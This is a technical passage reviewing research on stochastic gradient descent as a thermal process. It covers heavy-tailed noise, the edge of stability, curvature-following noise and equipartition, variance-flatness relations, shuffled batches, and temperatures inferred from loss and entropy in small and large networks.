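This test's main weakness is that it pools different weights. If some weights have much noisier gradients than others, the combined list can look heavy-tailed even though the noise in each weight is Gaussian. The test also assumes independent values, and perfectly correlated ones would give α = 1 whatever their distribution. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) examined the distribution across weights and the distribution across draws separately. The gradients across the weights at a single iteration followed a power law in 81.8% of iterations. The gradients for a single weight across repeated draws were Gaussian for 66.8% of the weights and followed a power law for none. The temperature depends on the variance across draws, so these results support a finite σ_g². The variance has to be finite anyway if the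 data set is finite and the weights are fixed, because a mini-batch gradient can then take only finitely many values.

The noise is still often far from Gaussian. *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Panigrahi, 2019) found that a Gaussian described the noise best at batch sizes of 256 and above, at least early in training. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that the noise belongs neither to the Gaussian class nor to the class that Şimşekli and colleagues proposed. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) reports large differences between the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. At a batch size of 64, about 94% of the weights in the first layer had Gaussian noise, but only 5% in the fourth layer did. The fourth layer's share rose to 74% at a batch size of 2,048.

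Heavy tails in the weights have a different cause and don't require unusual noise. In the regression above, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηu². At η = 0.5 this usually shrinks x, but it enlarges x when |u| > 2, which happens in about 5% of steps. An input of u = 3, for example, multiplies x by −3.5. A few such inputs close together carry x far from the minimum. Each doubling of the distance makes such an excursion rarer by a roughly constant factor, so the tail follows a power law. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that this can happen even if the data take only finitely many values. As *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points out, a heavy-tailed distribution of weights is therefore not evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise.

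The tail index of the weights is the α at which the average of |1 − ηu²|^α equals 1. At η = 0.5 it is about 2.9, so the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not. A variance measured in a simulation therefore converges slowly, because it depends heavily on a few rare excursions. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues approximate the index as 2B/(ηa) − B, which gives 3 at η = 0.5, whereas the continuous-time value is 5. At η = 0.1 the approximation gives 19, and a tail that steep has little effect.

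Above η = 2/3 the thermal loss is infinite, but the weight still has a stationary distribution, and its typical position is finite, until η reaches about 2.4. Equipartition and heat capacity are not meaningful in this range because both depend on the average loss.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues tested the theory on linear regressions with 100 inputs, learning rates from 0.02 to 0.2 and batch sizes from 1 to 20, with 1,600 runs per setting. The tail index fell as η rose or B fell, sometimes below 1, where even the mean is undefined. With RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, most estimates were near 2, the Gaussian value. They also estimated the tail index for neural networks, but thousands of repeated runs would have taken too much computation, so they treated all the weights in a layer as draws from one distribution. Those estimates are open to the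 same objection about pooling as the earlier ones for gradient noise.

### The edge of stability

A neural network's sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, changes during training, and the learning rate influences where it ends up. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) builds on a finding from full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise. Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained networks this way and saw the sharpness rise until it was near 2/η and then hover there, while the loss kept falling unevenly. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. The weights keep oscillating in this state even though the formula T = ησ_g²/2 gives a temperature of zero.

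On a true quadratic, a sharpness above 2/η would make the weights diverge. Damian and colleagues (2023) explained why networks avoid this, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the explanation to mini-batches. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, one full-batch step gives

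x′ = −(1 + ηy)x, y′ = y + η(p − ½qx²).

Here p is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and q measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it through the third derivatives of the loss. When the sharpness rises above 2/η, the oscillation grows until it brings the sharpness back below that value. The oscillation then shrinks, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

Mini-batch noise adds variance to x at every step. The sharpness stops drifting only if the average of x² is 2p/q, and because noise supplies part of the oscillation, the sharpness settles at a lower value. Liao and colleagues calculate that it settles ηqσ_g²/(4p) below 2/η, assuming that p and q stay constant and that x and y are nearly uncorrelated.

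On a fixed quadratic, more noise widens the spread. At the edge of stability, the average of x² along the sharpest direction stays at 2p/q, and more noise lowers the sharpness instead. The oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss, so if p and q stayed the same, a higher learning rate would shrink this contribution, whereas it always increases thermal loss. In practice p and q vary from place to place, so the comparison may not hold between whole training runs.

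Liao and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it was 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. The formula predicts a gap proportional to 1/B, but for the fully connected network they measured an exponent of −1.27 instead of −1. They tested this trend more thoroughly than the size of the gap, because the predicted size depends strongly on how one measures p. Andreyev and Beneventano tried several architectures and learning rates and found no consistent power law.

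Andreyev and Beneventano report that in mini-batch training, a quantity they call Batch Sharpness settled near 2/η at every batch size they tried, while the full-batch sharpness stayed lower. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient, averaged with more weight on larger gradients. At the minimum in the regression example, the full-batch sharpness is 1 but Batch Sharpness is 3, because examples with large u have both larger gradients and steeper parabolas. Batch Sharpness there equals 2/η when η = 2/3, the learning rate at which the variance of the weight becomes infinite.

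Andreyev and Beneventano also compared SGD with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. Gaussian noise did not keep the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η, whether its variance was equal in all directions or matched that of SGD noise for each weight. Randomly reweighting the training examples did keep it well below 2/η, because this also varies the curvature from step to step. A temperature calculated from the gradient noise alone therefore misses part of what determines where SGD settles.

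Oscillation alone doesn't show that training has reached the edge. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes that the loss in mini-batch training can keep oscillating for other reasons, such as ordinary thermal motion. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish thermal motion from oscillation at the edge by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size. Thermal motion widens and settles again, but at the edge the loss spikes and the weights move to a region of lower sharpness.

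This makes it difficult to change only the "temperature". In full-batch training, doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the ceiling on sharpness from 200 to 100, so comparing two finished runs mixes the effect of larger steps with that of a different landscape. Two runs with the same current η and B can also have different sharpness because of their earlier training. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness rose again but settled below the level it reaches when the whole run uses the lower rate. These experiments covered only image classification, without momentum or adaptive optimisers.

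The ceiling directly constrains only the sharpest directions. If the largest eigenvalue is 2/η, a direction a hundred times flatter has ηa = 0.02. With constant noise, its thermal loss is then within about 1% of T/2.

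## Trained image classifiers: gradient noise that follows curvature

Equipartition holds only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. In trained image classifiers, the strength of the noise is usually roughly proportional to the sharpness of each direction. The weights should then spread equally far in every direction, and the sharpest directions should account for most of the thermal loss. Measurements on a large classifier fit this prediction in the sharpest directions, but in flatter directions the weights fluctuate less than predicted, and researchers disagree about why.

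### Why sharper directions are noisier

In the one-weight regression of the previous section, an example with input u and label error e has a gradient of −ue at the minimum, and its own parabola has sharpness u². If every input doubles, the gradients double and their variance quadruples, but the sharpness quadruples too. The noise variance is therefore proportional to the sharpness, as long as the label errors are independent of the inputs. At a batch size of 1 the ratio between them is the variance of the label errors, and larger batches divide it by B. With s² now standing for this ratio, including the effect of B,

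σ_g² = s²a.

With several inputs, the noise covariance is s² times the Hessian.

A neural network behaves similarly if its output is nearly linear in the weights around the minimum. The rate at which a weight changes the output then takes the place of u. Where that rate is high, the gradients vary more between examples and the loss curves more. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability the network gives the correct label. For this loss, the two matrices match in a large data set if labels occur exactly as often as the network's probabilities imply, which is never quite true in practice.

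*Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) reviews how well the match holds. The theoretical arguments for it assume that the network's outputs are close to the labels, and Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that even a slight deviation can break the match. In measurements, however, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a close match in a convolutional image classifier and a reasonable one in a transformer. Thomas and colleagues found no exact match in their image classifiers, but the two matrices had a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional matrices.

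But cosine similarity mostly reflects the sharpest directions. Suppose two directions have sharpnesses 100 and 1 and noise variances 100 and 10. The noise variance in the flat direction is ten times what proportionality would give, yet the cosine similarity is 0.996. Kühn and Rosenow simulated a 500-dimensional quadratic whose noise covariance was the Hessian plus a small random matrix. The cosine similarity between the noise covariance and the Hessian was 0.96, a value Thomas and colleagues had found in real networks. Predictions based on exact proportionality held, except in the flattest directions.

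Even in linear regression, the noise covariance is not always proportional to the Hessian. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, show that it differs notably from s² times the Hessian when there are only slightly more examples than weights. The model then fits examples with unusual inputs more closely, so their errors are smaller and errors are no longer independent of inputs. The two matrices match exactly only with infinitely many examples.

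### Equal spread, unequal loss

For small steps, the variance of the weights along one direction is ησ_g²/(2a). With σ_g² = s²a, the sharpness cancels:

σ² = ηs²/2.

A steep direction pulls the weights back harder, but its noise is stronger by the same factor. The thermal loss, ½aσ², is now ηs²a/4, so it is proportional to the sharpness. Each direction has its own temperature, ηs²a/2. Adding up all directions gives a thermal loss of ηs²·trace(H)/4, where the trace of the Hessian H is the sum of the sharpnesses. The total heat capacity, as a slope against η, is therefore

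C = s²·trace(H)/4.

The table compares two ways of dividing a total noise variance of 7 between a direction of sharpness 6 and a direction of sharpness 1, at η = 0.01. In the first, both directions get the same variance. In the second, each direction's variance is proportional to its sharpness, with s² = 1. The values are small-step limits, within about 3% of the exact ones.

| | Noise variance σ_g² | Spread σ | Thermal loss |
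|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, a = 6 | 3.5 | 0.054 | 0.00875 |
| Constant noise, a = 1 | 3.5 | 0.132 | 0.00875 |
| Curvature-following noise, a = 6 | 6 | 0.071 | 0.0150 |
| Curvature-following noise, a = 1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.0025 |

With constant noise, the weights spread 2.4 times as far in the flat direction as in the sharp one, and both directions contribute equally to the thermal loss. If the noise follows curvature instead, the weights spread equally in both directions, and the sharp direction accounts for 86% of the thermal loss.

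The total is 0.0175 in both cases, because thermal loss summed over directions depends only on the total noise. A plot of loss against learning rate would therefore have the same slope, 1.75, whether or not equipartition holds. When noise follows curvature, the number of directions also can't be determined from the slope, since one direction of sharpness 1,000 contributes as much as a thousand directions of sharpness 1 combined. Counts such as the one for valley directions in GPT-2 depend on separately assuming equipartition.

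Equipartition can fail in this way without any circulation among the weights. Itin's condition for detailed balance in plain SGD is that the noise covariance and the Hessian commute, which they always do when one is a multiple of the other. The weights then follow a Boltzmann distribution for a different energy, which curves equally in every direction even if the loss curves much more in some directions than in others.

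### Linear regression with momentum

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) worked out this different energy for SGD with momentum in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*. They first observed that the weights of trained networks keep moving long after performance has levelled off. They continued training five standard convolutional networks on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for 10 more epochs (passes through the data). The size of the steps stayed nearly constant, while the distance from the starting weights kept growing.

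Kunin and colleagues model training as the motion of a bead with mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β, where β is the momentum coefficient. The bead moves in the training loss plus a weight-decay term, and gradient noise pushes it at random. In linear regression the loss is quadratic, so with constant noise the model has an exact solution. They checked the average path by training a linear network on CIFAR-10 images. Along the sharpest direction, the position and velocity matched the solution almost perfectly, including the oscillations that appeared when they changed the momentum.

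In the stationary distribution, the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution for what the paper calls a modified loss. This depends on the velocity as well as the position. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, its curvature with respect to position is proportional to

(a + λ)/a,

where λ is the strength of weight decay. For sharpnesses well above λ, this is the same in all directions, and the modified loss is the round bowl again. Flatter directions spread less, because weight decay pulls the weights back without adding noise. At a = λ the variance is half its value in sharp directions.

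The velocity part of the modified loss is proportional to v²/a, so the variance of the velocity is proportional to a. Large velocities are therefore more common in sharp directions, where a is larger.

The theory also predicts currents. On a graph with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, the point tends to circle clockwise, faster in sharper directions. This happens because a positive velocity moves the point to the right, and once it is to the right of the minimum, the slope of the loss reduces the velocity. Kunin and colleagues describe this as broken detailed balance, but a bead with mass on a spring in a warm fluid circles in the same way at ordinary thermal equilibrium. Physicists allow for this by reversing the velocities when they compare a motion with its reverse. By that standard, each direction in the model with curvature-following noise is in equilibrium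 on its own, but the model as a whole departs from ordinary equilibrium because the directions have different temperatures.

### A ResNet-18 that continues to train

To test the theory on a deep network, Kunin and colleagues continued training ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 256 and a momentum of 0.9. They estimated the 30 eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues and projected the path of the weights onto the first and the thirtieth, whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 6.

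The path covered both directions about equally, although the training and test losses were clearly steeper along the first. With equal noise in both directions, it should have been about 2.4 times as wide along the flatter one, as in the table. The velocities were larger in the sharper direction, as the theory predicts. Plots of position against velocity showed noisy clockwise rotations, and a frequency analysis confirmed that the two directions rotated at different rates. This is good evidence for noise that follows curvature in the sharpest directions, but it comes from a visual comparison in one plane and does not extend to the millions of flatter directions.

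The second test concerned speed. In the stationary distribution, the average squared length of a step should be

η²s²·trace(H)/(1 − β²).

Kunin and colleagues could not calculate s²·trace(H) for such a large network, so they estimated it from the step length in one run. They then used that single value to predict the speed at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum coefficients. The predictions matched the measurements, which suggests that the weights stayed in the same quadratic basin when these settings changed. But the match is little evidence of how the noise is divided between directions, since any noise with the same total variance would give the same speed.

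That total also sets the heat capacity. The thermal loss equals the average squared step times (1 + β)/(4η), provided every direction has reached its stationary spread and the noise is independent from step to step.

Over longer times, the squared distance from the starting weights grew as the number of steps raised to a power c. An ordinary random walk has c = 1, and movement with any other value is called anomalous diffusion. In the theory, c depends on how long velocities stay correlated. It is above 1 if a weight keeps moving the same way for many steps and below 1 if the weight soon turns back. A higher learning rate makes the weights oscillate, which should lower c, and c did fall in the experiments. Kunin and colleagues conclude that larger learning rates slow down long-range movement.

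A lower exponent does not necessarily mean a shorter distance, though. One example is a single quadratic with a = 1, σ_g = 1 and no momentum, where the weight starts at a random point of its stationary distribution. Between steps 10 and 20, the average squared displacement grows by a factor of 1.90 at η = 0.01 but only 1.35 at η = 0.1, which correspond to c = 0.93 and c = 0.43. The exponent is lower at the higher rate because the weight has come closer to the limit of its range, but the average squared displacement at step 20 is still about 50 times as large as at the lower rate.

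The batch size also affected c, though not monotonically, even though it has no influence on the damping of the oscillations. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) instead describes the long-run motion as diffusion through a porous space whose geometry is characterised by the learning coefficient, a measure of how much room there is among weights with low loss. On this account, the shape of the low-loss region matters, whereas Kunin and colleagues model the loss only as a quadratic bowl.

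### Closed loops and persistent currents

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, had earlier claimed that SGD in deep networks converges to limit cycles, which are closed loops that a system keeps retracing. In their theory the stationary distribution also follows a potential different from the loss, and part of the force on the weights drives motion around that potential instead of down it. Small batches and high learning rates take SGD further from equilibrium, and the effect can be large even if the noise does not vary with the weights. They note that networks tend to generalise well under the same conditions and suggest that the circulation is crucial to this, but the correlation does not establish a cause.

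Kunin and colleagues disagree about the loops. In their theory, each direction oscillates at a frequency set by its sharpness. Two oscillations combine into a closed path only if their frequencies are in a whole-number ratio, such as 2 to 3. The sharpnesses of a real network are unlikely to give such ratios, so the path should gradually fill a surface without repeating. The argument is convincing for a quadratic loss, but it does not settle the matter for plain SGD because it concerns motion between position and velocity. Chaudhari and Soatto's equation has no velocities, and its currents run between the weights themselves.

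Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, examined currents of this second kind. They measured the area that a pair of weights sweeps out around the minimum, counting anticlockwise motion as positive and clockwise as negative. In equilibrium, the positive and negative areas cancel on average. In SGD, the average area grew in proportion to time, so the weights kept circulating after their distribution had stopped changing. These experiments did not use momentum, so a bead's ordinary oscillation cannot explain the result. The noise must have varied with position or not been exactly proportional to the Hessian.

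Adhikari and colleagues also assigned each stretch of training an entropy production σ_e, which measures how much more likely the stretch is than its reverse. A result from modern thermodynamics, the detailed fluctuation theorem, states that

P(−σ_e)/P(σ_e) = exp(−σ_e).

For example, a stretch with an entropy production of 2 should be about 7.4 times as likely as one with −2. The relation held in a small regression network and in an MNIST digit classifier. This supports the view that SGD is in a steady state out of equilibrium, which temperature alone does not fully describe.

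The currents can persist even when artificial noise is added. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) studied the algorithm that Welling and Teh designed to sample from a Boltzmann distribution. The algorithm's mini-batch noise varies with the weights and breaks detailed balance, which biases the samples. The effect weakened as the batches grew, consistent with Chaudhari and Soatto's prediction.

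### Flatter directions that fluctuate less

In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) found that weights fluctuated less in flatter directions. If curvature-following noise had reached equilibrium everywhere, the weights would have fluctuated equally in flat and sharp directions. Their main network classified MNIST digits and had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Once the loss was changing only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for 10 epochs, typically with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50.

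They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the weights varied along each. The weights drifted steadily along the first direction and moved randomly along the others. With the drift excluded, the leading few dozen directions accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

To measure flatness, Feng and Tu moved the weights along one direction at a time and recorded the loss. They defined the flatness F as the width of the region in which the loss stayed below e (about 2.72) times its value L₀ at the solution. The profiles fitted

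L = L₀ exp(4x²/F²),

which has a sharpness of 8L₀/F² at the solution. In equilibrium at a single temperature, the variance of the weights would be proportional to F². They measured roughly

σ² ∝ F⁻⁴

at several learning rates and batch sizes. Doubling the flatness thus cut the variance to about a sixteenth, where equilibrium would have quadrupled it. In terms of sharpness, the variance grew roughly as a². Constant noise predicts 1/a, and curvature-following noise in equilibrium predicts no dependence at all.

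Feng and Tu call this the inverse variance-flatness relation. They explain it by treating each mini-batch as a separate loss function with its own minimum and curvature. In a flat direction, the mini-batch minima lie further apart, but each pulls much more weakly. Feng and Tu measured both effects and found that their combination makes the noise variance proportional to about F⁻², and hence to the sharpness.

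They then derive the inverse relation. Because L₀ is small late in training, the loss pulls the weights back very slowly, so they neglect this pull and treat the motion as a random walk. The variance is then proportional to the noise, which gives σ² ∝ F⁻². The predicted exponent has the same sign as the measured one but is only half as large, which they attribute to simplifications in the theory.

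### Time, energy and the choice of weights

Neglecting the pull of the loss means assuming that the weights have not had time to reach their stationary spread. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, reach a similar conclusion from the discrete updates. They take it as an empirical regularity that noise is proportional to curvature, and add a small constant so that a perfectly flat direction still has a little noise. The variance of the weights settles in sharp directions but keeps growing with the number of steps in nearly flat ones. In their experiments on vision and language networks, the two kinds of motion were clearly separated.

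The slow relaxation of flat directions is enough to produce an inverse relation in a finite run. With curvature-following noise and η = 0.01, weights that start at the minimum reach 86% of their final variance after 1,000 steps in directions with sharpness a = 0.1, but only 18% at a = 0.01 and 2% at a = 0.001. Since the final variance is the same in every direction, the variance among the flattest directions is nearly proportional to the sharpness. This effect should weaken as the measurement window grows.

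Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the paradox comes from using the wrong energy. Near a stable minimum, they construct a potential for which the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. The weights always vary more along flatter directions of this potential, as in ordinary physics. This removes the apparent conflict with statistical mechanics, but it doesn't explain why the loss and the potential differ in the way Feng and Tu observed. Any Gaussian distribution is a Boltzmann distribution for some quadratic potential, so the construction would also work if they had observed a different relation between variance and flatness.

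Xiong and colleagues also simulated a network with two hidden layers, and found neither the equilibrium relation nor Feng and Tu's power law. At a learning rate of 0.1, the variance scaled as a direction's PCA rank to the power −2.5, and the noise as rank to the power −1.3. They calculated the sharpness from the stationary equation, which makes it proportional to noise divided by variance, so it rose as rank to the power 1.2. This calculation assumes that every direction has reached its stationary spread. A flat direction that has barely begun to spread has a small variance, which makes it appear sharp. The simulations are therefore weak evidence against the inverse relation.

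Gross and colleagues derive the relation in a two-layer linear network and attribute it to the coupling between the layers. They find no such relation with a single layer. A network with two weights shows how coupling can have this effect. Suppose its output is uvx, where the input x has an average square of 1, and the minimum lies at u = 1 and v = 2. A small change in u alters the output twice as much as the same change in v, so the loss has sharpness 4 along u and 1 along v. The gradient noise always pushes u and v in the ratio 2 to 1, so u has four times the variance of v.

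Here the full Hessian has only one direction with positive sharpness, and the spread along it is the usual ηs²/2. The inverse relation appears only when u and v are examined separately. Feng and Tu likewise examined one layer of a larger network, so coupling to the other layers may have contributed to their result.

An inverse relation also does not prove that probability is circulating. Adhikari and colleagues' earthquake model, an alternative to SGD, shows the same relation but reaches equilibrium on a different loss landscape.

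### Batches drawn without replacement

Most training code shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch, so the noise in successive steps is not independent. Suppose two examples push a weight in a flat direction by +1 and −1. If SGD draws one of them independently at every step, the weight performs a random walk. If it uses each once per epoch, the second push cancels the first, and the weight ends every epoch where it started.

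Kühn and Rosenow calculated the effect for an epoch of M batches. If the weights barely move during an epoch, its gradient noise must add up to zero, so any two batches in it have a correlation of −1/(M − 1). This is tiny for a single pair, but a flat direction retains the effect of many steps, and over a whole epoch the cancellation is complete. In a sharp direction the weights forget each push long before the epoch ends, so the cancellation hardly matters. The two regimes meet at a sharpness of

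a_cross = 3(1 − β)/(ηM),

where the relaxation time is a third of an epoch. Above a_cross the usual formula applies, and curvature-following noise gives equal spread. Below it, the variance is

σ² ≈ η²σ_g²M/(6(1 − β)²),

which no longer contains a separate factor of 1/a. With σ_g² = s²a, the variance is therefore proportional to the sharpness, and flatter directions fluctuate less even after an unlimited time.

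They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs with a falling learning rate, it classified every training image correctly. They then held the learning rate at 0.0007 for 20 epochs, or 20,000 steps, and measured the fluctuations along the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The momentum was 0.9 and an epoch had 1,000 batches, so a_cross was 0.43. Only 35 of the eigenvalues were above it.

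The weights were still drifting at a roughly constant velocity, so Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this drift. Below the crossover, the variance then grew as the sharpness to the power 1.08, close to the predicted exponent of 1. Weight decay could not have caused this, because its strength was 0.0001, about 50 times smaller than the smallest of the 5,000 eigenvalues, which was about 0.005.

A control experiment supports the explanation. Drawing batches with replacement removed the negative correlations and made the spread equal over a much wider range of sharpness. The spread still fell in the flattest directions, where 20,000 steps were too few. The results also held in a 20-layer ResNet, with a less certain exponent of 0.82 ± 0.10, and in LeNet across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum coefficients.

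Kühn and Rosenow suggest that PCA made Feng and Tu's exponent too large. PCA ranks directions by how much the weights happened to vary in a limited sample. In a 12,000-step simulation with the same curvature and noise in all 2,500 dimensions, PCA produced large apparent differences between directions. In the first layer of LeNet, the variance grew as the sharpness to the power 1.02 along Hessian eigenvectors and 1.54 along PCA directions. Feng and Tu's result corresponds to a power of about 2. The choice of directions therefore explains part of the gap, but correlated batches can produce an inverse relation even without PCA.

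These findings are compatible with the equal spread in ResNet-18. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so Kunin and colleagues' settings give a_cross ≈ 0.6 if they shuffled the data in the usual way. Kühn and Rosenow's theory predicts equal spread along both eigenvectors if the thirtieth eigenvalue is above a_cross.

Their calculation still assumes a quadratic loss and noise that does not depend on the weights. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) argues more broadly that results based on diffusion do not carry over to shuffled data, because the noise in different steps is neither independent nor centred on zero. Adhikari and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the weights only once per epoch. They find that shuffling also changes the effective loss landscape, and that the spread measured at these intervals is typically smaller than when sampling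 with replacement.

For LeNet, the smaller fluctuations in flat directions cut the predicted thermal loss over the 5,000 eigenvectors by 62% compared with equal spread. They also change how it depends on the learning rate. Below the crossover and without momentum, the thermal loss of one direction is

η²s²a²M/12.

Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the thermal loss of a flat direction to a quarter and that of a sharp direction to half. As η falls, the crossover moves to higher curvature, so more directions enter the quadratic regime, and no single heat capacity describes the whole range. Multiplying the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor, which keeps η/B fixed, still leaves the thermal loss unchanged on both sides of the crossover as long as the steps remain small, because s² and M are both proportional to 1/B.

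## Networks that can and cannot fit all their training data

The formulas in the previous sections give a temperature based on the gradient noise. In their free-energy experiments, Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead infer it from the average loss and the entropy of the weights, both measured during training. In networks too small to fit all their training data, this temperature rises steadily with the learning rate. In networks large enough to fit everything, it rises steadily only at moderate learning rates. At low rates it falls towards zero and training converges, because the gradient noise disappears along with the errors.

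"Small" here means small relative to the training data. Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that many of today's largest models count as small because their training sets are too large to memorise. A large model fine-tuned on a small data set is the opposite case.

### Temperature from loss and entropy

One hypothesis is that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises the free energy F = U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights' stationary distribution, and T is some increasing function of the learning rate.

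For each learning rate η, they look for the value of T that makes U − TS lower at η than at any other learning rate in the sweep. At that lowest point, a slight change in the learning rate changes U and TS by the same amount, so

T = dU/dS.

If a slightly higher learning rate adds 0.02 to the loss and 4 to the entropy, for example, T is 0.005.

On a quadratic with D directions, equal noise in all of them and small steps, this definition gives back the familiar temperature. The weights have variance T/a in a direction of sharpness a. Each direction therefore adds T/2 to the loss, and ½ log T plus a constant to the entropy:

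U = DT/2, S = (D/2) log T + constant.

The sharpnesses affect only the constant. A small increase dT raises U by (D/2)dT and S by (D/2)dT/T, so dU/dS = T.

If the noise differs between directions, dU/dS is the average of the directions' temperatures. In the earlier example of curvature-following noise, with sharpnesses of 6 and 1 and η = 0.01, the two temperatures are 0.03 and 0.005, so dU/dS is 0.0175. Of the distributions that SGD reaches at different learning rates, the one at η = 0.01 still has the lowest free energy at T = 0.0175. But a Boltzmann distribution at this temperature has the same average loss and 0.36 more entropy, so its free energy is lower. SGD can therefore pass the test without having a single temperature or minimising free energy over all distributions.

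In their later paper on the ideal-gas analogy, Sadrtdinov and colleagues test free-energy minimisation only in simulations with equal noise, because when the noise is unequal, the energy is a potential with no known general formula rather than the loss.

### Small and large classifiers on a sphere

For the main experiments, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two sizes. The small one, 8 channels wide, could not fit all 50,000 training images, but the large one, 64 channels wide, could. Both contained normalisation layers, which make the output depend on the direction of the weight vector but not its length. A step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, so the effective learning rate would change with the length. To prevent this, they rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step.

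They trained for 1.6 million steps at each of 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1, with a batch size of 128. They drew each batch independently, which avoids the correlations that shuffled data produce.

The setup comes from Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*. They found that training converges, settles into a chaotic equilibrium with a steady loss, or diverges, depending on the effective learning rate. Weights on a sphere cannot grow without bound, so divergence here means the network does little better than guessing.

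Entropy is much harder to measure than loss, since an accurate estimate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights D. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used an approximation based on N = 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of training. They linked each vector to its 50 nearest neighbours, added up the lengths of all the links to get L, and calculated

S = D log L − (D − 1) log N.

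The result is off by an unknown constant, but the constant cancels in dU/dS.

In the small network, loss and entropy both levelled off, except at the lowest learning rates, where 1.6 million steps were too few for them to do so. Both rose with the learning rate until they approached the values for weights spread evenly over the sphere. Sadrtdinov and colleagues left out the lowest and highest learning rates and calculated T from the remaining 18, which ran from 0.00018 to 0.01. T increased throughout this range.

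At the 11 learning rates from 0.001 to 0.0052, T rose with roughly the same power of η in the large network as in the small one, but T was much lower. The lower values are consistent with U = DT/2, since the large network's loss is spread over many more weights.

At lower learning rates, the large network's loss and entropy kept falling until the end of training. Because the run had not reached a stationary distribution, Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated dU/dS between successive points of the same run, and this ratio decayed towards zero. They suggest that the final temperature drops abruptly to zero below some learning rate, as a superconductor's resistance does below a critical temperature. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and in ResNet-18.

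The decay of dU/dS adds little to the observation that training converges. Suppose the weights approach the minimum of a quadratic loss without noise. At distance r from the minimum, the loss U is proportional to r². If the distances between recent weight vectors shrink in proportion to r, the estimated entropy S is D log r plus a constant. Then dU/dS equals 2U/D, which is positive and falls to zero with the loss, so noiseless gradient descent would also appear to cool down. Measurements of the gradients are better evidence that the noise disappears.

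### Why the noise disappears

If a loss is never negative and its average over the training set is zero, every example's loss must be zero. Each example's loss is then at its minimum and has a gradient of zero, so no mini-batch changes the weights. In the regression with random inputs, the variance ηs²/(2 − 3η) is zero at every learning rate below 2/3 when the label noise s² is zero.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate the difference with great circles, the largest circles that fit on a sphere. Each training example is one circle, and its loss is the squared distance from the weights to the plane of that circle. Two different great circles always cross at two opposite points, but three generally have no point in common.

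With two circles, each step moves the weights closer to one of them, shortening the distance to that circle by a fraction of about 2η. Where the circles cross, both distances are zero, so no step moves the weights. SGD with a batch size of 1 converged to such a point at every learning rate tried. Each run was stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁶.

In the version with three circles, the circles surround the best point at equal distances. The three gradients at that point average to zero, but each has a length of 0.38, so every step pushes the weights towards one of the circles. The noise variance along any direction is 0.074. The formula ησ_g²/2 then gives T = 0.0026 at η = 0.069 and T = 0.00009 at η = 0.0024, two of the learning rates used. In the simulations, the weights kept moving around the best point, and they moved more widely at higher learning rates.

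For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, a constant learning rate is provably enough when every example can be fitted. Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, showed that the error shrinks exponentially if the average loss also curves upwards in every direction. Their learning rate is limited by the sharpest example's loss when each batch is a single example, and by the sharpness of the average loss, which can be much lower, when batches are large.

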